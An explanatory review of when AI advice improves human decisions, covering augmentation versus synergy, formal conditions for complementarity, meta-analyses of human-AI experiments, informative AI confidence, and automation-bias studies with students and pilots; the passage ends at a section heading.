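# Which characteristics of a decision predict whether AI assistance improves it

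## What it means for AI to improve a decision

AI advice, in the broad sense, is any machine output that reaches a person who then makes the decision. Examples include a fire alarm that prompts a pilot to shut down an engine, a statistical score that gives a judge an estimate of a defendant's chance of missing trial, and a list of possible diagnoses that a language model (a program that generates text) produces after a doctor types in a patient's symptoms. A spam filter that deletes mail by itself doesn't give advice, because no person makes a decision after it runs.

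People sometimes make better decisions with AI advice than they would have alone, but often they do no better, and sometimes they do worse. The result depends partly on the AI system and how it presents its output. It may also depend on the decision itself, such as how much there is to read or whether the person has facts that the system lacks. If features like these predict the result, an organisation can tell in advance where AI advice is worth having. But it first has to define what counts as an improvement, and the definition is not obvious.

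### Better than what?

A dermatologist working alone might classify 70 out of 100 moles correctly, while a program working alone gets 80 right and the dermatologist with the program's advice gets 75. The dermatologist makes five fewer errors with the advice than without it, but five more than the program makes alone.

Researchers distinguish augmentation, in which the human with AI advice does better than the human alone, from synergy, in which the two together do better than either does alone. The dermatologist achieves augmentation without synergy. Many papers call synergy "complementarity", and Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write it as L_HAI < min(L_H, L_AI), where L_H, L_AI and L_HAI are the errors that the human, the AI and the two together make on a set of cases with known answers.

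The comparison that matters depends on whether the clinic could hand the task to the program. If a doctor will make the decision anyway, because the law or the patients insist on it, the practical test is augmentation. If the program could decide alone, a result of 75 is an argument for letting it, and only synergy justifies the doctor's time on grounds of accuracy. A result can pass the first test and fail the second only when the AI is more accurate than the human, because otherwise any result that beats the human also beats the AI.

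Both tests leave out a good deal. Ferrario and colleagues point out that one can compute such a score only after learning the true answers, so it cannot guide a doctor who is with a patient. The score is also relative, so a human and a program that both perform badly achieve synergy if they do slightly less badly together. The total can improve while errors accumulate in one group of patients. A gain of half a point counts the same as a gain of ten, whether the assistance added a few seconds or an hour to the decision. Counting errors also requires a right answer, and for some decisions informed people will never agree on one.

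### Seven characteristics and the usual claims about them

Seven features of decisions come up again and again as possible predictors.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of information | The amount of material that the decider has to go through | Finding one fraudulent charge in a year of bank statements |
| Dependence on context | The answer turns on contextual information: relevant facts that the human has and the AI lacks | A navigation app picks a street that, as the driver knows, the market blocks on Saturdays |
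| Novelty | The case differs from those in the AI's training data or in the human's experience | A baker decides how many loaves to bake for the town's first music festival |
| Expertise | The skill that the decider brings from training and practice | A mechanic and a first-time car owner listen to the same engine noise |
| Disputed values | Informed people disagree about how to weigh the outcomes; such a decision is value-laden | Siblings agree about their father's health, but not about whether his safety or his independence should come first |
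| Ambiguity | The facts, the options or the meaning of a good outcome are unclear | A couple plans a "memorable" anniversary |
| An opponent | Someone gains by making the human or the AI err; this is an adversarial setting | An email in the bank's name asks for a password |

The usual view is that AI and humans bring different strengths to a decision. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) credits AI with speed, consistency and the ability to find patterns in large amounts of data. It credits humans with an understanding of context, moral judgement and the practical know-how to interpret ambiguous or new situations. It also warns that AI can fail silently and with high confidence in unfamiliar conditions, and that humans become less vigilant as they tire. On this view, AI advice should help most when there is a lot to read, and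 a human should matter most when context, novelty, values or ambiguity dominate.

It is less clear whether AI helps novices or experts more. A novice has more to gain from good advice, but an expert is better placed to notice bad advice. The effect of an opponent is also unclear. Someone who learns how a program responds can prepare inputs that fool it, but opponents can also fool people who decide without AI.

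Managers meet a simpler version. In MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a briefing from 2026, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Center for Information Systems Research sort decisions by ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity for them is how clearly data determines the answer, which is narrower than the definition in the table. Risk is what happens if the decision is wrong, including how hard it is to undo. They illustrate the four resulting boxes with One New Zealand, a telecommunications company:

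- Routine decisions are low on both counts. An example is picking out groups of customers for a marketing campaign. The advice is to automate them and have a person watch for patterns.
- Consequential decisions have clear answers but costly errors, such as whether an AI agent may upgrade a customer's plan. People set limits and handle the exceptions. One of the company's limits was never to get a price wrong.
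- Exploratory decisions are ambiguous but cheap to reverse. The AI produces ideas for a campaign and the staff choose among them.
- Strategic decisions are ambiguous and costly, such as how to balance demand against capacity in the network. Executives decide, and the AI supplies analysis and options.

The grid is based on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies. The interviews are evidence of how managers divide the work, but nobody measured whether the decisions in any box became more accurate. One gain the briefing quantifies, a 60% cut in the time needed to build a customer list, is a gain in speed. Risk is an odd predictor here, since it determines how much harm an error does, not whether advice makes errors rarer. The grid also leaves out the decider's expertise and whether there is an opponent.

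### Formulas, firefighters and the broken leg

Most of these claims predate current AI. They come from two schools of psychology that disagreed about experts for decades. Daniel Kahneman belonged to the sceptical school, which collected experts' failures, and Gary Klein to the admiring one, which collected their successes. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, which they wrote together in 2009, compared the two schools.

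The sceptical school goes back to Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians, mostly psychologists, and simple statistical formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as success at college or reoffending. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but they were more accurate in almost every study. Later results were less one-sided but still favoured the formulas. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by William Grove and colleagues that covered 136 studies. The formula was more accurate in 63 of them and the clinician in 8, and 65 showed no difference.

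Much of the formula's advantage is consistency. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg used the judgements of 29 clinicians who had to tell psychotic from neurotic patients on the basis of 11 personality scales. He fitted a formula to each clinician's past judgements, then tested both the clinician and the formula on new cases. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on. It used no information that the clinician lacked, but it applied the same weights every time, which the clinician did not.

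Meehl allowed one exception. If a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but a friend knows that he broke his leg this morning, the friend should ignore the formula. A broken leg is too rare for the formula to include, but it is clearly decisive when it happens. Nearly every argument for keeping a human in charge of a statistical system is a version of this example. But people also believe they have found such exceptions when they haven't, and the mistaken cases feel much the same to them as the real ones.

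Klein's evidence came from people whose intuition worked, such as fire commanders who sensed that a house was about to collapse and neonatal intensive care nurses who spotted infected infants before blood tests came back positive. He and Kahneman concluded that such intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and the person has been able to learn them through long practice with quick, unequivocal feedback. Nurses meet both conditions. Stock-pickers don't meet the first, because a reliable public sign that a share is cheap would already have raised its price. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician whose predictions of which patients would develop typhoid came true because he infected them himself by examining their tongues with unwashed hands.

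Three of their other points bear on AI advice. First, expertise is specific to a task, so auditors who are good with accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting fraud. Second, confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, which is a problem because people usually rely on it when deciding whether to overrule a machine. Third, people can become skilled at activities that involve an opponent, such as poker and warfare, because good moves reliably improve the odds even though the outcome is uncertain.

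Kahneman and Klein also list the requirements for building a good algorithm: the right variables, a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, benefits that justify the cost, and conditions that will not soon change. Several of the seven characteristics describe the absence of these requirements. Novelty means that there are no similar cases, or that conditions have changed. Ambiguity and disputed values mean that nobody can say what outcome to measure. In 2009, most such decisions would have had no algorithm. A language model will produce an answer anyway, and that answer is hard to check without an outcome measure.

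### One hundred cases

Meehl compared clinicians with formulas, and Kahneman and Klein asked when to trust an expert's intuition. Answering those questions isn't enough to predict how well a person will decide when given a machine's answer.

Suppose that, on 100 yes-or-no cases, the AI alone gets 80 right and the human alone gets 70 right. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the human is equally accurate whether the AI is right or wrong. Both are then right on 56 cases (70% of 80), only the AI is right on 24, only the human is right on 14, and both are wrong on 6. With only two possible answers, they agree when both are wrong, so they disagree on 24 + 14 = 38 cases.

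Now the human sees the AI's answers, keeps every answer on which the two agree, and settles the disagreements, getting a share q of them right. The number of correct decisions is

56 + 38q.

A person who always keeps their own answer settles 14 of the 38 disagreements correctly (37%) and ends up with a total of 70. A person who always accepts the AI's answer settles 24 correctly (63%) and ends up with 80. Augmentation therefore requires q above 37%, and synergy requires q above 63%. Tossing a coin over each disagreement would give q = 50% and a total of 75, on average. The dermatologist's 75 is better than the 70 they would get alone, but no better than choosing at random between their own answer and the AI's.

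If the accuracies stay the same but the errors overlap more, as they would if the human and the AI found the same cases hard, both are right on 66 cases, only the AI on 14, only the human on 4, and neither on 16. They now disagree on 18 cases, so the total correct is 66 + 18q. Beating the human is easier than before, requiring a q above 22%, but beating the AI requires a q above 78%. Even settling every disagreement correctly gives a total of only 84, compared with 94 before. The table also includes the opposite extreme, in which the two never err on the same case.

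| Errors | Both right | Only AI right | Only human right | Both wrong | q to beat the human | q to beat the AI | Best possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never shared | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 40% | 60% | 100 |
| Independent | 56 | 24 | 14 | 6 | 37% | 63% | 94 |
| Overlapping | 66 | 14 | 4 | 16 | 22% | 78% | 84 |

The AI's accuracy relative to the human's matters just as much. If the AI gets 95 cases right instead of 80, with the same human and independent errors, the human must settle 89% of disagreements correctly to improve on the AI alone.

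Three quantities determine whether AI assistance improves a decision: the AI's accuracy relative to the human's, their error overlap (how often both are wrong on the same case), and the human's ability to tell which of them is wrong. A characteristic of the decision can affect the result only by changing at least one of these. Contextual information should reduce the overlap and help the human notice the AI's errors. A large volume of material should raise the AI's accuracy relative to the human's. Novelty may make both less accurate and make it harder for the human to tell which of them is wrong.

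Automation bias means giving AI advice more weight than it deserves, either by following wrong advice or by missing something the AI does not flag. Here, a human with automation bias would defer to the AI in too many of the 14 cases where only the human is right. Under-reliance means giving the advice less weight than it deserves, so the human would reject it in too many of the 24 cases where only the AI is right.

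### Formal conditions for synergy

An override is a human decision that departs from the AI's recommendation. In the example, a person who starts from the AI's 80 correct answers gains one with each right override and loses one with each wrong override, so they beat the AI exactly when more than half of their overrides are right. With ten right overrides and nine wrong ones, they would have 81 correct answers.

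Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove this in general. If the human keeps agreed answers and the AI is more accurate, synergy holds if and only if overrides are right more often than wrong. They present this as a mathematical form of Meehl's exception, in which the human has to find real broken legs more often than imaginary ones. If the human is more accurate, synergy holds if and only if switches to the AI's answer are right more often than wrong. When people sometimes abandon agreed answers, synergy also requires that the net gain from overrides and the net gain from switches each exceed the net loss from dropping those answers.

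They then applied the conditions to seven sets of clinical data, in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer (from a simulated AI in most of the studies) and decided again. The doctors' second answers were more accurate than their first in all seven, but more accurate than the AI's in only three. The largest failure closely resembles the worked example. Doctors who used endoscopy videos to judge the risk of bleeding were right 73% of the time alone and 78% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 83% of the time. They disagreed with the AI 1,510 times and settled 52% of those disagreements correctly. They would have needed to settle about 68% correctly to beat the AI.

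In all four failures the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and the counts from Campagner and colleagues suggest that the doctors relied on it too little. In those four datasets the doctors kept their first answer in between 68% and 87% of disagreements, and when they did, they were wrong more often than right. Having to commit to an answer before seeing the advice may have encouraged this. Campagner and colleagues instead describe the failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it. The gains over the first answers may not all come from the advice, since a second look at the same case can help even without it.

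This condition describes success after the fact and gives no method for achieving it. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) shows that no simple rule, such as going with whichever party is more confident, can guarantee it. The paper assumes that both parties are calibrated, meaning that of the cases to which a party assigns a 90% chance, 90% turn out positive. Even then, any fixed rule that converts the two probabilities into a yes or a no will do worse than the less accurate party in some situations, unless it practically always defers to the same party. This is because an AI's 90% is correct across all the cases that receive 90%, but the true share may be far lower among those where the human disagrees, and the probabilities alone are not enough to tell.

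The only safe exception is when one party is certain. A calibrated party that assigns a probability of exactly 0% or 100% is always right, so one party can decide every case unless the other is certain that it is wrong, as in the broken-leg example. Being very confident is not enough. The theorem concerns guarantees, however, and a rule that fails in some situations may do well in most. Peng and colleagues argue that knowing whether it will requires either that the parties' errors are independent or that there is a record of who was right in past cases of the same kind.

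Often there is no such record, because the AI or the task is new. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask what a person can still gain who does not know how good the AI is. Their baseline is the human alone, so the question is about augmentation. The person estimates some quantity and may shift the estimate towards the AI's. If the two parties' errors are negatively correlated, so that one tends to be too high when the other is too low, and the AI's output has at least some known minimum relation to the truth, a small shift is sure to reduce the average squared error. If the errors are positively correlated, that guarantee exists only when

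γ < δ × n.

Here γ is the largest covariance between the two parties' errors that the person considers possible, δ is the smallest covariance between the AI's output and the truth, and n is the share of the variance in the person's own estimates that is noise. An accurate expert has a small n, so the guarantee holds only if the two parties share very little error.

Byun and Wilder measured how closely the errors of OpenAI's GPT-5 models correlate with human errors. The correlation was 0.96 on questions about future events and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social-science experiments. Prompting the model for contrarian reasoning lowered these to 0.50 and −0.34, the only negative correlation any of their prompts produced. Part of the 0.96 correlation would exist between any two forecasters, because an event that surprises everyone pushes all their errors in the same direction.

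## What several hundred experiments show when pooled

Researchers have run hundreds of experiments comparing people who decide alone with people who get AI advice. The results conflict, partly because the experiments use different tasks and different AIs, often with only a few dozen participants per group. A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments and looks for moderators, features associated with better or worse results.

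*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that reported how the human alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. Many experiments tested several versions of the advice or scored several outcomes, which gave 370 comparisons. Most of the AI systems classified cases or predicted numbers rather than generating text.

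They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in units of the standard deviation, corrected for small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a gap of 5 points. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Human with AI advice, compared with | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
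| The AI alone | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| Whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Whichever did worse alone | 1.14 | 0.90 to 1.38 |

On average, then, there was augmentation but no synergy.

A human and an AI working together can score higher on average than the human alone, and apparently higher than the AI alone, yet lower than the better of the two, because which one is better changes from one experiment to the next. Suppose the human scores 60 and the AI 90 in one experiment, the human scores 90 and the AI 60 in another, and the two together score 80 in both. The pair's average is 5 points higher than the human's and the AI's, but the pair scores 10 points below the better party in each experiment.

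Chance makes the test stricter still, because an experiment measures each average with some random error. If the human, the AI and the pair are all equally good, the higher of the two solo scores is probably too high, and the researcher compares the pair with that score. When both solo averages have a standard error of s, the higher one overstates the truth by s/√π on average, or about 0.56s. For a group of 25 people, s is about 0.2 standard deviations. If the AI's score is equally uncertain, the pair will seem to have a g of about −0.11 although it is no worse than either party. This distortion could explain part of the −0.23, but it shrinks when one party is far better, because luck then rarely changes which one scores higher. A hospital has to choose between a doctor and a program before it knows which would have scored higher, so the pair has a lower standard to beat there.

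Synergy is not rare, even though the average is below zero. Among decision tasks scored by accuracy, the human-AI pair beat the better of the two working alone in 140 of 315 comparisons, or 44%.

### Hotel reviews and birds

The moderator with the clearest effect was whether the human or the AI performed better alone. The average g for synergy was 0.46 when the human was better and −0.54 when the AI was better.

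Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with two tasks from a single study. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, recruited 225 online workers and had each classify 30 items. Some spotted fake hotel reviews, and others identified birds in pictures. The AI was equally accurate on both.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
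|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The advice added 14 points to the human score on hotel reviews and only 9 on birds, yet only the birds count as synergy.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The results fit this idea if we assume, as in the earlier example of 100 cases, that human and AI errors are independent and that people keep the answers on which they and the AI agree. On hotel reviews, participants would then have resolved about 60% of their disagreements with the AI correctly, but they needed 69% to match the AI's accuracy. On birds, when either they or the AI, but not both, were right, participants would have chosen the right answer about 86% of the time, and they needed only 61% to match their own unaided accuracy.

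Skill may not fully explain this. The researchers told participants that the AI was 90% accurate, but it was right on only 73% of the items they saw, because a third of the items came from groups on which it did badly. Some participants also saw warnings about those groups. Cabrera and colleagues found that the value of such warnings depended on how obvious the AI's failures already were and on whether people could supply the right answer once they knew the AI was wrong. Whether a person notices a mistake can therefore depend on how obvious it is, as well as on their overall skill at the task.

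### Why a stronger AI helps people but makes synergy harder

Suppose again that a human alone gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no cases right and that errors are independent. Suppose also that the human settles 70% of disagreements with the AI correctly, no matter how good the AI is.

| AI alone | Only the human is right | Together | Gain over the human | Gain over the better party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 28 | 74 | +4 | +4 |
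| 80 | 14 | 83 | +13 | +3 |
| 95 | 3.5 | 89 | +19 | −6 |

As the AI improves, the human has more correct answers to adopt, so augmentation grows. But adopting the AI's answers only lets the pair match the AI. To outperform it, the human has to correct its errors, and a better AI makes fewer. In the last row, the human must settle 89% of disagreements correctly to match the AI, so someone who settles only 70% correctly is rejecting a lot of good advice.

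In the pooled data, augmentation averaged 0.74 when the AI alone was better than the human alone, and 0.40 when the human was better. So the positive synergy in the second group does not mean that advice from a weaker AI is more useful. When the human is better, synergy and augmentation are the same comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed the 121 comparisons in that group separately, and both measures came to 0.39.

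Relative skill may also help explain another of their results. They separated decision tasks, in which people chose among fixed options or gave a number, from creation tasks, in which they produced open-ended work. Synergy averaged −0.27 for decisions and 0.19 for creation. The creation figure is based on 34 comparisons and is not distinguishable from zero, but the difference between the two is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work mixes human inspiration with routine filling-in that AI can do well. However, in creation tasks the pair beat the AI by far more than it beat the human (1.07 against 0.52), while in decision tasks it beat the human by more than it beat the AI (0.65 against 0.22). This suggests that the AI was usually worse than the human at creating and better at deciding, which by itself would make synergy easier to achieve in creation tasks.

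### The update for generative AI

Most of those experiments used systems that are now old. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using studies that barely overlap with the first set. AI agents built on OpenAI's GPT models did most of the work. They screened 15,495 records, reviewed the 2,403 papers that looked relevant and extracted 1,955 comparisons from the 420 that qualified.

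| | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Synergy | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Comparisons behind the synergy figure | 370 | 171 |
| AI stronger than the human | More augmentation, less synergy | More augmentation |
| AI explains its answer | No clear effect | More augmentation |
| Human and AI divide the work | No clear effect | More augmentation and more synergy |
| Participants are crowdworkers | No clear effect | Less augmentation |

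The two main results held. In the 2024 data, average synergy rose from −0.56 in experiments published in 2020 to 0.11 in those from the first half of 2023, which suggested progress. The −0.35 for generative AI does not continue that trend, although the tasks are different. Generative AI may be better at helping people and also harder to improve on, as in the last row of the worked example.

Relative skill was again the strongest predictor of augmentation. The pair outperformed the human by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the human was. Vaccaro and colleagues make no similar claim about synergy in describing their results, so the update does not confirm the split between 0.46 and −0.54. The lack of a wide margin when the human was stronger gives some reason to doubt the 0.46, which also measures augmentation.

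The result for division of labour may have changed because more data are now available. Only 4 of the 370 earlier comparisons involved a fixed split of the work, and their average synergy of 0.22 had a very wide margin of error. The change for explanations may simply reflect greater reliance on the AI. Cabrera and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations made people rely more on the AI whether it was right or wrong. If the AI is better than the person, relying on it more will raise augmentation even when the person has become no better at spotting its errors.

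The synergy figure comes from only the 54 of the update's 451 experiments that tested the AI alone. These may differ from the rest in other ways. Leaving out 8 outliers changes their average from −0.35 to −0.20, which is still clearly below zero.

The automated pipeline is another source of uncertainty. As what they call a sanity check, the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves. They also had an agent built on a different company's model, Anthropic's Claude, audit 30 per stage. The agent found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. It agreed with 90% of the decisions at the first screening and 83% at the full review, where the disagreements came from papers it could not open. Neither check is large enough to show how many eligible studies the pipeline missed, and models from different companies can make the same mistakes.

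### Learning when the AI is wrong

People can learn when to trust an AI only if they find out which answers were correct. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) checked whether participants in the 74 studies of the 2024 meta-analysis had that chance. Only 10 of the studies included a condition with feedback on whether answers were correct. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback.

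Synergy averaged 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. This is weak evidence that feedback matters, since the data are only about 2.4 times as likely if it does as if it doesn't. The evidence is much stronger for studies in which the AI explained its answers, where the ratio was 21 and synergy averaged 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Where the AI gave no explanation, feedback had no apparent effect. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can check them against results. This could be why explanations made no difference in the 2024 average, which combined studies with and without feedback.

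The 0.30 estimate comes from only 24 comparisons, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied feedback within a single experiment, so studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues added each of the original moderators to their model, and the direction of the effect did not change.

The result agrees with Kahneman and Klein's view that intuition deserves trust only after practice with quick, clear feedback. Many of the experiments tested people who were new to the AI they used, whereas a doctor or an analyst might use the same one for years. But years of use do not guarantee feedback. For example, an employer who rejects an applicant on an AI's advice never learns how well that person would have done the job.

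An AI can also help people find its errors by stating how confident it is, but in the 2024 meta-analysis, showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, argue that the value of showing confidence depends on whether the AI is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. They tested this with 110 people, who watched a three-second animation of coloured dots and named the most common of four colours. Participants then saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could change their own answer before learning the correct one. Each person did this 100 times with one of five assistants, whose accuracy and confidence the researchers had set.

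The second column of the table gives the chance that the AI's confidence is higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. At 50%, its confidence is no help in deciding which answers to trust.

| AI accuracy | Chance that a right answer carries more confidence | Human before advice | Human after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 50% | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 76% | 55% | 69% |
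| 66% | 89% | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 99% | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 99% | 57% | 78% |

Among equally accurate assistants, the gain over the better party rose from 1 point to 12 as the confidence became more informative. The assistant in the last row was 11 points less accurate than the others, but people did better with it than with three of them.

This property is different from calibration. An AI that is right 66% of the time and reports 66% confidence on every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot help anyone settle a disagreement. Calibration is also easier to fix afterwards, by rescaling the numbers, whereas getting an AI to report higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones usually means changing the model or its training.

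The experiment varied the AI's confidence directly, so it is better evidence of cause than a moderator in a meta-analysis. However, the conditions were favourable, because a figure of 99% means the AI's confidence almost gives away the answer, and participants could learn what the numbers meant from immediate feedback over 100 rounds. Li and Steyvers also show mathematically that informative confidence stops mattering when people are only guessing, because they should then always follow the AI.

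### What the averages cannot predict

Both meta-analyses pool results that vary widely. Random sampling error accounts for only about 2% of the variation in synergy in the 2024 data and about 6% in the update. The 2024 estimates imply that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 1.1 around the average of −0.23. An organisation that knew only the average therefore could not rule out a large loss or a large gain.

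The augmentation figures may also be too high. In both analyses, smaller experiments reported larger effects, as would happen if small studies with disappointing results often went unpublished. The pooled scores combine accuracy, speed and quality, so a g of 0.5 may mean fewer wrong diagnoses in one experiment and faster writing in another.

The evidence on moderators is weaker than the evidence on averages. Vaccaro and colleagues tested moderators one at a time, although features of experiments tend to occur together. Crowdworkers, for example, may benefit less from AI because of who they are, or because researchers give them different tasks. In the update, the researchers did not correct for the number of moderators they tested, and they describe the results as ideas for new experiments.

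Of the seven characteristics that might predict the value of AI advice, the 2024 analysis coded only expertise. Average synergy was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts, and average augmentation was 0.67 for experts and 0.63 for non-experts. But a doctor reading scans and a crowdworker sorting birds differ in more than expertise, so these averages are weak evidence of how experts and non-experts would compare on the same decision.

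The researchers did not code the volume of information, dependence on context, novelty, disputed values, ambiguity or the presence of an opponent, and the moderators they discuss in the update do not include these either. The distinction between decisions and creation comes closest to ambiguity, but an open-ended task can have a clear goal. Disputed values could hardly appear, because only experiments that scored performance qualified.

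The hotel review and bird tasks differ in one of the missing characteristics, which is whether the decision-maker has an opponent. People who write fake reviews want readers to believe them, while nobody gains if a birdwatcher mistakes one species for another. The tasks also differ in whether the human or the AI is better alone, and the pooled data cannot separate the two explanations. Separating them requires a closer look at particular kinds of decision, including what the human knew that the AI didn't and whether anyone wanted them to fail.

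## Automated alarms and recommendations in cockpits and control rooms

Many of the usual claims about where machines help come from research on aircraft and industrial plants, where computers monitored gauges, sounded alarms and recommended actions decades before language models existed. This research mainly concerns two of the seven characteristics, high information volume and novelty. An airliner or a chemical plant has more instruments than one person can watch, and when a rare failure occurs, the operator may never have seen one like it.

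### The work that automation leaves to people

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that when engineers automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, the operators are left with the tasks the engineers could not work out how to automate. These are mostly monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and automation makes both harder.

Even highly motivated people cannot watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Operators therefore need automatic alarms, but someone must still notice when an alarm fails. Some plants made operators keep a log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Nor can anyone check a computer's decisions as it makes them if the company installed it because it can weigh more factors than a person, and faster.

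Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. After a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. Operators who control a process by hand also keep track of its current state, and some used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn it. An operator who takes over in an emergency has no time for that, although the emergency probably calls for unusual actions. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely get to practice.

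Her paper is mainly an argument, but she cites experiments on workload. In one, people controlled a single process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer. An aid saves effort only if people leave some of its output unchecked, and errors in that part can get through.

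### Four stages of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four parts of a decision that a machine can help with.

| Stage | What the machine does | Example from a cockpit |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Collects and displays data | A display shows nearby aircraft |
| Analysing information | Combines data or makes a prediction | Software predicts that two flight paths will cross |
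| Choosing | Recommends or selects an action | An instruction tells the pilot to climb |
| Acting | Carries out the action | The autopilot climbs |

Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. At the choosing stage, for example, a machine might list all the options, narrow them to a few or recommend just one. Automating any of the first three stages can produce AI advice.

The scheme helps explain why two equally accurate aids can affect people differently. A pilot can follow an instruction without looking at the situation, but still has to look at it to choose a response to a prediction.

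### Missing prompts and wrong prompts

In the 1990s, the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues tested whether people neglect their instruments when an automated aid also monitors them. They distinguished two forms of automation bias, errors of omission (missing what the aid did not flag) and errors of commission (following a wrong instruction from the aid).

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students. They used a joystick to follow a moving target on a computer screen while watching a map and four gauges for events that required them to press a button. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do.

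The aid was right on 88 of the session's 100 events, failed to announce 6, and on the other 6 gave an instruction that contradicted the gauges or the map. The researchers told the students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

| Events | Students without the aid | Students with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid correct (88) | 71.9 correct | 83.0 correct |
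| Aid silent (6) | 0.2 missed (3%) | 2.4 missed (41%) |
| Aid wrong (6) | No instruction to follow | 3.9 wrong instructions followed (65%) |
| All 100 | 83.7 correct | 88.7 correct |

Skitka's statistics imply a Hedges' g of about 1.1 for the gain on events that the aid handled correctly, and about 1.5 for the increase in missed events. Overall, people did better with the aid than without it (augmentation), with a g of about 0.5. But the aid alone was right on 88 events, and people using it did hardly any better than that (almost no synergy).

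Students without the aid correctly handled almost all of the 12 events on which it failed (83.7 − 71.9 = 11.8), so human and machine errors hardly overlapped. This is the most favourable case in the earlier example of 100 cases. A student who followed the aid when it was right and the instruments when it was wrong would have scored nearly 100, but students with the aid got fewer than 6 of those 12 events right.

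In that earlier example, the human always had an answer to compare with the AI's. A student who relied on the aid instead of checking the gauges had no answer of their own when it stayed silent, so there was no disagreement to settle. The order of events may matter, since the doctors studied by Campagner and colleagues had to give a diagnosis first, and most tended towards the opposite error.

The students underestimated the aid's reliability, so blind faith does not explain their errors. They put it at about 82%, both for announcing events and for giving correct instructions, when it was 94% for each. Students who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility made more errors of omission (correlation 0.44) and commission (correlation 0.66). However, they answered those questions after the task, so the feeling may partly result from how they had used the aid.

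A second experiment tested remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second person made no difference to either kind of error, although the second person also had multiplication problems to solve. Displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction did not help, and neither did telling students they must verify. Teaching them about the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of 6, but did not reduce omissions. Knowing about the errors may prompt people to check an instruction in front of them, but it gives them no cue to act when the aid shows no instruction.

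These were students with no lives at stake, and professionals might be more careful. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, gave pilots of highly computerised aircraft similar opportunities for error. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire.

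On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots answered that a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. This suggests they did not shut it down just because they judged losing a good engine safer than ignoring a real fire. Aviation Today also mentions a separate study with a comparison group, in which 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, against 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment, a difference that is harder to explain by caution alone.

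In the study by Mosier and colleagues, telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance had no clear effect, but pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Some pilots also remembered signs confirming a fire, though no such signs had appeared. Such false memories would make it hard to learn from the mistake.

### How reliable an aid has to be

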